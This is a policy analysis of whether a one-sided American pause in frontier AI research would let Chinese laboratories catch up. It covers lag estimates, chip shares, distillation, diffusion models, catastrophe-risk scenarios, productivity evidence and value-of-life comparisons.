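The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) puts the lag at about eight months. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyber skills, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It used a method from educational testing, which estimates both students' ability and questions' difficulty from the students' answers, and applied it to 35 models and 16 benchmarks. V4 Pro came out about level with GPT-5, which had been released roughly eight months earlier. It scored 800 on the agency's scale, and the best American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260, each give or take 28 points. That difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about twelve times V4 Pro's.

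By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro got 96 per cent on one mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 got 99 per cent. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, which developers couldn't train for because they hadn't seen it, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. CAISI is part of the American government, which wants the United States to be ahead, but it committed to its list of tests before it had the results.

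Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. That comparison doesn't separate models by country, but the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the same figure for Chinese models, citing a September report from Mozilla.

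In August, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* pointed out that estimates also differ because laboratories release models only every few months. Suppose American laboratories release a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in May, and a Chinese laboratory releases one that scores 103 in July. The Chinese model is six months behind the last American model it beats, but only two months behind the next one above it. scaling01 prefers to draw a line through the American scores, which gives a lag of just under five months.

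Percentages can make the lead look as if it has vanished. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford University's AI Index. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3 per cent the lowest on record. Abiri had cited 1.7 per cent for February 2025, so these figures probably don't all measure the same thing. None of them can be converted into a lead in months. If scores on a test rise slowly, a gap of 3 per cent can take a year to close.

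The lead also varies by skill. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July 2026 American and British government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 per cent for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American models. For a government that mainly fears cyberattacks, the American lead may therefore be longer than the general indices suggest. It may be longer in general too, because these comparisons use released models, and American companies sometimes hold back a stronger one, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview.

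Four to eight months seems a fair summary of the 2026 measurements, and the AI Futures Project used the same range in August for its estimate of the raw lead.

### Who has the chips

The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had about 15 per cent. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the shares at 77 and 12 per cent in May 2025. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* put the ratio at about nine to one in October 2026. The three estimates may not count the same things, so they don't make a reliable trend, but they suggest that the American advantage has grown from about five to one. CNAS, a Washington think tank, said in June 2026 that export controls had left China with a "large and growing deficit in computing power".

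China is not years behind America, even though it has far fewer chips. RAND's explanation is that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with a sixth of America's compute can still train a few competitive ones. The shortage does mean that China can try fewer research approaches, support fewer companies and serve fewer customers.

American compute is also divided among companies. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. The group calculated that if the Chinese government pooled two thirds of the country's chips in one project, the leading American company would have only one and a half to two times as much compute as that project. An American pause might give Beijing a reason to pool its chips, a step that Triolo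 said would show that Beijing believed in a race to AGI.

The group doubted that China's large supply of engineers could make up for the shortage, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model of AI progress, having a thousand times as many top-class researchers makes the work go only 25 times faster.

Export controls have made AI research in China more expensive. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated in 2025 that Chinese companies paid about 60 per cent more for compute than they would have without the controls. The controls take effect slowly because companies can keep using chips they already own. DeepSeek bought a large number of chips just before the restrictions began, so its success in early 2025 is poor evidence for Triolo's view that the controls have largely failed.

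Chips still get through in several ways:

- Smugglers may have moved about $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia, judging by trade data that Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described in October. That is small beside the $53 billion that Alibaba alone plans to invest in AI.
- Chinese developers use chips in foreign data centres remotely, which CNAS lists alongside smuggling.
- Since December 2025 Washington has allowed approved customers to buy Nvidia's H200.

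China's own chips add little so far, with Huawei's output for 2026 estimated at 4 per cent of Nvidia's. SMIC, the Chinese company trying to replace Taiwanese chip production, lacks extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands has made. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected China to produce significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if enforcement of the controls stayed mediocre, and by the late 2030s if it became strict. On that forecast, domestic chips would do little to help China catch up faster in a pause that began in 2027.

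### How American work reaches China

Chinese laboratories lag only a short way behind despite having so few chips, partly because they don't have to discover everything themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs*, a laboratory short of compute can keep up by finding better algorithms and data faster than its richer rivals, reproducing their innovations, or training on their models' outputs. Only the first option would be unaffected if those rivals stopped their research.

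Much of the borrowing is open and ordinary. The AI Futures Project notes that a developer can learn a lot about a competitor's model by reading the competitor's published papers and documentation or by talking to the model. Companies also hire each other's researchers and ask them what they know. American developers borrow too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, July 2026) reported that prominent American companies were building products on Chinese open-weight models. This saves them money but does little to help them advance a frontier they already lead.

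In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The homegrown part consists of Chinese compute, talent and data. The derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return from America, research help from American models, and training environments (sets of practice tasks for a model) that Chinese laboratories buy. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it plausibly matters a great deal and American companies could do something about it.

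Anthropic made the largest public accusation in 2026. In a statement quoted in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, it said that the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic objected to the false accounts and the copying of a competitor's abilities, but it accepts distillation as a normal way for a company to make smaller versions of its own models. Toner (2026) likewise told a Senate committee in April that developers invented the technique for that purpose.

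The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much the copying helped. At 1,000 words each, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion words, while developers pretrain their models on trillions. But answers from a stronger model can improve a model far more per word than ordinary text, and a laboratory can ask for the kind it lacks.

According to Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, all three accused laboratories are independent companies that struggle to get good data, unlike laboratories inside larger firms. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) denies that distillation is the main cause of Chinese progress. It argues that American outputs give a model an excellent start in learning to reason, but that Chinese laboratories would not suffer massively without them. It also disputes the moral charge, on the grounds that Western laboratories "distil" human experts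 by paying companies such as Scale and Mercor billions of dollars for worked solutions in mathematics, medicine and finance. The Chinese Commerce Ministry was apparently also replying to an accusation of distillation when it made its angrier charge of "technological hegemony".

The essay may be right about distillation, but Chinese laboratories could still depend heavily on American work through other channels. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, the argument in Washington was about this broader dependence, as the title *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) suggests. Anthropic itself says China is close behind because of its talented researchers and loopholes in the export controls, as well as distillation.

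Chinese developers can close the gap gradually by reading papers and querying models, but stealing a finished model's weights would close it at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as such theft remains possible.

### From the raw lead to the catch-up time

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out how borrowing affects the catch-up time in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Let *G* be the gap in capability between leader and follower. Each month the follower gains an amount *a* from its own research, and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap. The follower's speed is therefore

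$$a + \delta G$$

A wide gap gives the follower a lot to copy. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed, and the copying slows down as it shrinks:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -(a + \delta G)$$

Solving this from a starting gap $G_0$ gives

$$G(t) = \left(G_0 + \frac{a}{\delta}\right)e^{-\delta t} - \frac{a}{\delta}$$

which reaches zero after

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}, \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

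Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops, so diffusion then supplies a share *u*/(1 + *u*) of the follower's progress.

The raw lead comes in through an assumption that the follower was keeping pace until then. A follower moving at speed $a + \delta G_0$ takes $G_0/(a + \delta G_0)$ months to cover the distance, and that is the raw lead. Dividing the catch-up time by it leaves a formula in *u* alone:

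$$\frac{T}{\text{raw lead}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

If the raw lead is six months and catching up takes twelve, the ratio is 2. That requires *u* to be about 3.9, and 3.9 divided by 4.9 is about 80 per cent. This follows because a follower that did everything itself would cover six months of progress in six months, whether or not anyone was ahead of it. If it needs twelve, it must have slowed down, and in this model only a loss of diffusion can cause that.

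The table shows such a follower's progress through the year. One unit is the amount each country advanced per month before the halt.

| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Follower's speed per month | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |

During the year the follower does as much research as before but advances six units instead of twelve. Its research hasn't changed, so the displacement rate for research is zero. The rate for progress is −0.5, because the leader gave up twelve units and the follower lost six.

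The twelve-month figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and nobody has measured it. The group bases it on the claim that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan infers the 80 per cent from the twelve months, so citing the 80 per cent as evidence for the twelve months would be circular.

The inferred share is also sensitive to the raw lead. If the catch-up time stays at twelve months but the raw lead is four months, the ratio rises to 3 and diffusion must supply 94 per cent of Chinese progress. If the raw lead is eight months, diffusion has to supply only 58 per cent. Both leads are within the range of the 2026 measurements.

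It seems more useful to run the formula the other way, and ask how long China would need for a given share of diffusion:

| Share of progress from diffusion | Raw lead of 4 months | Raw lead of 6 months | Raw lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 80% | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 94% | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |

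The estimates in the table run from four months to two years, mostly because nobody has measured the share. If Chinese laboratories are mostly copying, as their American critics say in the argument over distillation, they would slow down sharply without a leader, and the United States could pause for fairly long without losing its lead. If they could do nearly as well without American work, China would catch up in little more time than the raw lead. The claim that China steals everything is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that it would race ahead of a paused America, unless it stole a finished model first.

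### How slowly the leader can go

A slowdown is safer for the lead than a halt. If the leader moves at a steady speed *ν*, the gap tends towards

$$\frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

A leader that advances at least as fast as the follower can through its own research (*ν* ≥ *a*) is never overtaken, because the follower runs out of things to copy before it catches up. A slower leader eventually loses its lead unless it reaches its final goal first.

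In the six-month example, the follower's own research is worth about 0.2 units a month. If American research slowed to half speed, the gap would shrink from 6 units to about 2.2 and stay there. The lag measured by an outside tester would fall only from six months to about four and a half, but the time the follower would need to catch up if American research then stopped would fall from twelve months to just under seven. If American research instead slowed to a tenth of its normal speed, the follower would overtake it after about 16 months.

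Gan's full model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. It assumes that research speeds up as models improve and that compute doubles every six months. Under these assumptions, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The leader normally uses half its compute for capability research, but could keep its lead by using only 0.86 per cent. The plan that leaves American companies 5 per cent for this purpose would keep them well above that level.

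That margin depends on a very weak follower. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research equals what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. By Parrack's figures, the leading American laboratory has about three and a half times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese laboratory would then work at about 53 per cent of the American speed on its own, against 13 per cent in Gan's main case. When Gan models stronger followers that also start six months behind, one working at 42 per cent of the leader's speed catches up in 7.6 months, and one at 71 per cent in 6.0. So if Parrack is right about research speed, China would catch up roughly seven months after American research halted.

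Putting Parrack's ratio into Gan's formula also raises the minimum research share, from 0.86 per cent to about 14 per cent of the leader's compute. An American company limited to 5 per cent would then lose its lead if the rule lasted long enough. The AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would advance capabilities by as much as another 5 per cent of compute, but the total would still be below 14 per cent.

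Parrack compares only compute, and Chinese laboratories may get less out of each chip because they have poorer data or less experience. Parrack also concludes from the same numbers that the leading American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own research compute, and use the rest for safety and security. That would allow a large slowdown, though not a complete stop.

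Policy can lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, which roughly represents tighter chip controls, raises it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3. Gan does not consider what each measure would cost or whether it is feasible. The gains are modest compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, though a theft of model weights would shorten the catch-up time by far more than any of these measures lengthens it.

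### Rules that could make the world less safe

Gan also asks what happens to the risk of catastrophe if the United States adopts a pacing rule while China races. Some rules that make American laboratories safer turn out to make the world more dangerous:

| What the leader does | Chance of a global catastrophe | Part that begins in the follower's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13% |
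| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 10% |
| Gives 5% of compute to capability research and 25% to safety | 41% | 31% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 47% |
| Does research only with older models | 87% | 36% |

If one ignores the follower, the risk ceiling reduces the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the rule about older models reduces it to 68 per cent. Both rules slow development most when models are already very capable. The leader therefore spends many months at the most dangerous stage, which gives the follower time to reach it too, with poorer safety research. Fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole period, so less of it falls at that stage.

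This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's advice to make progress slowest late in AI development. That advice makes sense for a single developer or for countries that slow down together. It is riskier if China is close behind and doesn't slow down. The group's later preference for caps on research compute fits Gan's result better.

The percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project's illustration, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. The table's figures depend even more on the assumption that the first country to build AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything somehow ends the danger from both programmes. If the follower's programme remains dangerous afterwards, the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent in a race, 94 per cent with the 12-month pause and 86 per cent with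 the fixed shares. A one-sided pause would then achieve very little, which would be a strong reason to want China in an agreement.

The model also fixes China's behaviour in advance. In it, Chinese laboratories don't work harder when they see a chance to lead or relax when the pressure falls, so the model can't show whether restraint would cause displacement.

### Measuring what China borrows

Gan's equation suggests a direct test. If the follower's speed is *a* + *δG*, then a graph of the speed of Chinese progress against the size of the gap should be a straight line whose slope is the rate of diffusion (*δ*) and whose height at a gap of zero is the speed of China's own research (*a*). Epoch AI's index contains gaps of between four and 14 months, which might be enough variation to try this. But Chinese compute, spending and experience changed over the same years, and a researcher would have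 to separate their effects from that of the gap.

To measure the effect of distillation alone, a laboratory could train two otherwise identical models, one with a stronger model's outputs and one without, and compare them. American companies could also watch what happens after they block a batch of fraudulent accounts. If distillation matters as much as the companies say, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax should then fall behind Chinese laboratories that have plenty of their own data.

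Neither experiment would measure the effects of hiring, published research or stolen algorithms, but the timing of Chinese advances would help to. If Chinese laboratories usually adopt a new technique a few months after Americans reveal it, and seldom introduce one first, the one-year estimate looks reasonable or even low. If they often develop new techniques independently, the catch-up time is probably not much longer than the four to eight months that testers already measure.

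## How large the productivity gains are and what restraint would cost

If American laboratories paused for a year, the United States would wait longer for better models, even if it kept its lead. The economic cost of waiting depends on how much AI raises productivity, meaning output per hour of work. Estimates of that gain are largest for single tasks, smaller for companies and smallest for whole economies.

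### Single tasks

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant at different times, comparing those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Less experienced agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

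A later field experiment at Alibaba had similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI shortened customer-service chats and raised customers' ratings, but the researchers detected no fall in the number of customers who had to try again. AI also seemed to disrupt the best agents' routines. Counting only issues closed per hour would have missed both problems.

The evidence on programming has changed more. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per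 cent.

These were experts working on code they knew well, with the tools of early 2025. METR (2026), which had hired them for the trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. The ten from the original group now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less. Both results are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because developers avoided the experiment when AI helped them most. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalysed the data and found speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on the context. Such trials get harder to run as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

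Larger experiments found gains even with older tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company trials covering 4,867 developers, some of whom were randomly given an assistant that suggests code. Those with the assistant completed 26 per cent more tasks, though the data are consistent with anything from about 6 to 46 per cent. Studies also measure productivity differently. Of the 14 studies in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), nine timed tasks, four counted commits (recorded batches of code changes) and one counted lines of code. Counting lines can mislead, because a developer who writes the same program in twice as many lines scores higher without producing more.

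### From tasks to products

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) tracked tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, when the company was introducing two coding agents. Engineers who adopted one merged about 24 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, than they would have otherwise. They already had older AI tools, so the figure measures what a newer generation added, which is the kind of gain a pause would delay. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and a merged change may be worth very little.

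Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers through to the finished product. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 per cent more commits but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025. Judging by ratings and download counts, however, people did not spend more time on new apps or download more of them in total. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

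Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a "weak link" model, in which AI's output is worth little until people have reviewed, combined and released it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If *A* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort that turns it into a product, and both have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

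$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Starting from *A* = *H* = 1, raising *A* to 2.8 increases output by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited amount of code would increase it by only 26 per cent. Beyond that, output can grow only if people do more of the remaining work or AI takes it over too.

Firms also have to pay for the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite a report that Meta's heaviest user used 281 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million.

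### Whole economies

Forecasts for the whole economy once differed by a factor of about twenty. In 2023 Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for a decade. A year later the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, expected it to raise productivity by only about 0.7 per cent over the decade, or 0.07 points a year. He assumed that firms would profitably hand just under 5 per cent of work to AI within ten years and save about 14 per cent of the cost of that work, and he multiplied the two figures. Both forecasts predate the coding agents that Microsoft introduced.

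Official statistics can't yet show which was closer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of American productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure to 2.4 per cent on 8 December. Productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, and has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since 1947. An optimist who treats the first rate as normal can credit AI with 0.9 percentage points of the latest growth, while a sceptic who prefers the second can credit it with 0.2. Neither calculation separates the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

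Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reported that productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter alone, a large upward revision from 3.6 per cent. Economists did not say how much of this growth came from AI, and still described gains from AI as something they expected. Figures for single quarters are also unreliable. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 per cent. It must have lowered that figure later, because in December it called 4.9 per cent the highest rate since 2020.

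The March release also revised hours worked downwards. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised measured productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year, although the output already recorded had not changed. That increase is nearly three times the whole effect of 0.07 points that Acemoglu predicted, so an effect that small would be almost impossible to detect.

### Why the gains shrink on the way up

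Giving people access to a tool doesn't ensure that they use it. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying one of the new agents were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it. The habit of using such tools spreads from team to team, and probably more slowly between companies that share no managers.

Checking AI output takes up some of the time saved. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. A firm can remove the checking bottleneck by reorganising its work, but it has to spend money before it sees a return. Economists have noted that electricity and computers also took a long time to raise growth, because firms had to rebuild their routines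 around them.

Workers' own reports of their gains are also hard to interpret. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Part of the difference comes from work that people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building an attractive dashboard that nobody needed. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents were not a random sample.

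Better models would therefore add less at first than their test scores suggest, and companies could use a pause to catch up with the models they already have. But in Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 per cent, while all generations of tools together raised them by 30 per cent. Laboratories that had stopped at autocomplete would have missed most of that gain.

### What a pause would take away

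People who say that no country will give up the gains from AI usually combine three possible losses:

- Losing the models already in use. A ban on AI services would cause this, but a pause on training would not.
- Getting better models later. This loss falls on everyone who would have used them.
- Letting another country's companies earn the profits. This happens only if foreign laboratories overtake the paused ones or take their customers, and it affects the developer's country far more than other countries.

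The measured gains in customer support and programming all come from existing models, so they show only that later models may be valuable too.

A simple calculation gives the cost of getting better models a year late. Take an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, and suppose that new models would raise its growth by a fixed amount every year for ten years. A one-year pause moves that decade back by a year. The delayed economy is then one year's extra growth smaller in each of the ten years, and catches up in the eleventh. If *b* is the extra growth per year, the total loss is about

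$$10 \times b \times \$30\ \text{trillion}$$

This ignores discounting, which would lower the total, and the economy's other growth, which would raise it.

| Extra growth from new models | Loss in each year | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | $21 billion | $0.21 trillion |
| 0.5 points | $150 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 1.5 points | $450 billion | $4.5 trillion |

The lowest and highest rates are the old forecasts of Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs, and the middle one is an assumption between them. Both forecasts covered all generative AI, including models that would stay in use during a pause, so if they were right, using them overstates the cost of a pause. But the calculation also assumes that the economy eventually catches up. If it never did, and future losses were discounted by 2 per cent a year after allowing for growth, the totals would be about five times as large, or $7.5 trillion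 at the middle rate.

### Comparing the delay with a catastrophe

Whether restraint is worth giving up a few hundred billion dollars a year depends on how much danger the delay removes, and economists have a standard way to compare the two. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use as the value of preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than average American output per person in a year ($85,000).

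Counting only the 340 million Americans alive today, a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone is an expected loss of $34 trillion, more than seven times the largest total in the table. A one-year delay in the middle case would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by about 0.04 percentage points.

Jones also calculates how much a country should spend on reducing the risk, and gets 15.8 per cent of national income a year for ten years in the main case. That seems too high on the paper's own figures. It would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent, which is worth only $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. But the comparison with a delay uses only the value placed on a life, which doesn't depend on this result.

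A better objection is that countries don't behave as if lives were worth that much. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, looked at American spending on deflecting asteroids, another threat that could kill everyone. That spending implies a value of only about $0.75 million a life. The table shows how far a one-year delay would have to lower the risk at each value:

| Extra growth from new models | At $10 million a life | At $0.75 million a life |
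|---|---|---|
| 0.07 points | 0.006 points | 0.08 points |
| 0.5 points | 0.04 points | 0.6 points |
| 1.5 points | 0.13 points | 1.8 points |

At the lower value, someone who estimates the total risk at 1 per cent would reject a delay in the high-growth case even if the delay eliminated the risk. But the asteroid figure describes what governments have done, and Chevalier agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI.

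Much faster growth would make a delay more expensive. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting if AI raised growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. If *U* is the total welfare that people can expect, the highest acceptable risk is

$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_{\text{without AI}}}{U_{\text{with AI}}}$$

How much welfare people would lose through restraint depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer, which economists describe with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. When it is 2 or 3, the welfare that consumption can provide has a ceiling.

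| *γ* | Acceptable risk for 10% growth | If AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent. Longer lives change the answer so much because they are the same kind of benefit as avoiding extinction, and they don't lose value as people get richer.

The best economic argument against delay is that AI could save lives. Jones supposes that it could cut the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If a pause postponed that by a year, each person's chance of dying that year would be half a percentage point higher, so the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about the same amount to break even, whatever the value of a life. Many of the people who died would be old, however, and would lose fewer years than the average victim of a catastrophe.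 AI is also unlikely to halve death rates as soon as a new model appears. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators, and expects AI to overload them unless they reform. If regulators are the bottleneck, a year without new models might delay treatments by much less than a year.

Jones's percentages compare using AI with never using it, whereas a country that pauses can still have the benefits later. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if the risk can fall in the meantime. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension of the model written for the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the option of a pause. With its corrected code, some pause is best in certain cases. Jones also points out that AI capable of transforming living standards is the AI most likely to be dangerous. It would be inconsistent to count explosive growth as a loss from a pause while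 assuming that AI is only as risky as an ordinary product.

All these calculations assume that a pause makes people safer, but a one-sided pause might not. In Gan's least favourable scenario, such a pause removed only about a twentieth of the risk. A twentieth of a 1 per cent risk is 0.05 percentage points, which would just justify a delay in the middle case at $10 million a life but fall well short in the high-growth case. If restraint let a more careless laboratory take the lead, the risk could rise, and the pause would not be worthwhile however small the productivity gains were.

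### Gaining without leading

Most of the people in these studies used models that others had built. Microsoft's engineers gained from Anthropic's Claude Code. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied support agents, including international staff, whose English improved with the assistant. To get such gains, a company needs access to a model and chips to run it on, but neither it nor its country needs a frontier laboratory.

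A country that buys its AI from abroad gives up the developer's profit. If a foreign model saves a company $100 and costs it $20, the company's country keeps $80 of the gain, and the developer's country gets the $20, less the cost of running the model. Competition increases the buyer's share, because a developer can't charge much more than its rivals or than the cost of running a similar open-weight model. METR's respondents appear to value AI far above the price of a typical subscription. The median respondent would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep it for a month, though METR considers this weak evidence.

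The profits still matter, most of all to the United States, whose companies earn a large part of them and whose government taxes them. They also explain why companies race, since a developer that falls behind loses customers, even if those customers lose nothing by switching to a better product. But a government that mainly wants growth should care more about how many of its firms use AI than about who trained the model, and China's AI Plus targets are for how widely AI is used.

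National income can also rise without most voters noticing a gain. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7 per cent of output in pay and benefits, the lowest share since records began in 1947. AI may have had little to do with this, but the low share is a reason to doubt that higher productivity automatically creates public pressure to continue AI research.

Chevalier warns that if rich countries alone limit AI development, countries that need the money more may take greater risks to develop it themselves. The danger is real if they can earn large profits from frontier research, but smaller if they can get most of the growth by importing models, because frontier research would then bring them much of the risk and only a small part of the gain.

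### If access is cut off

A government could reply that it can't count on buying AI from abroad. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants democracies to share chips and the economic benefits of AI within a coalition and to deny chips to adversaries, so that joining becomes steadily more attractive than staying outside. A country that expected to be outside the coalition would have a strong motive to develop its own models and chips.

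The cost of losing access to an AI system depends on what can replace it. In spring 2026, for example, Microsoft announced that most of its engineers would lose Claude Code within about a month and told them to move to a similar tool, GitHub's Copilot CLI, which Microsoft owns. A country that was cut off might turn to an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw after publication. If the best open-weight model is four to eight months behind the frontier and new models add 0.5 percentage points to yearly growth, using it costs a $30 trillion economy about $50 billion to $100 billion a year.

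Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025. Building a frontier laboratory as insurance would therefore probably cost a medium-sized country more than the growth it protects is worth. The United States and China are large enough for the insurance to make economic sense, especially if new models add more than 0.5 points to growth.

Open-weight models are an imperfect safeguard. Their developers could stop publishing them, and Chinese companies that give their models away while they are behind might well charge for them once they lead. A country without enough chips also can't run the models for all its firms. American firms would still have the last models developed in the US and most of the world's chips, so at first they would lose only the extra growth from China's later improvements.

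The fear of a cut-off is much more reasonable if the gap is years instead of months. Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A government that believed this would want its own frontier research for military reasons, even if imported models gave its companies every productivity gain.

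## What happened when one country restrained other technologies

Nobody has paused frontier AI research for long enough to measure how much of it would move abroad. But governments have restrained several other technologies while foreigners remained free to continue. Showing that a restraint moved work abroad requires some estimate of what foreigners would have done without it.

### Bitcoin mining in China

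Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete for newly created coins. In September 2019 China had 75.53 per cent of the world's mining capacity. Rauchs's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021) found that China's share was already falling sharply before June 2021, when the government ordered miners to stop. World capacity dropped 38 per cent that month, roughly the share China still had, according to Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021).

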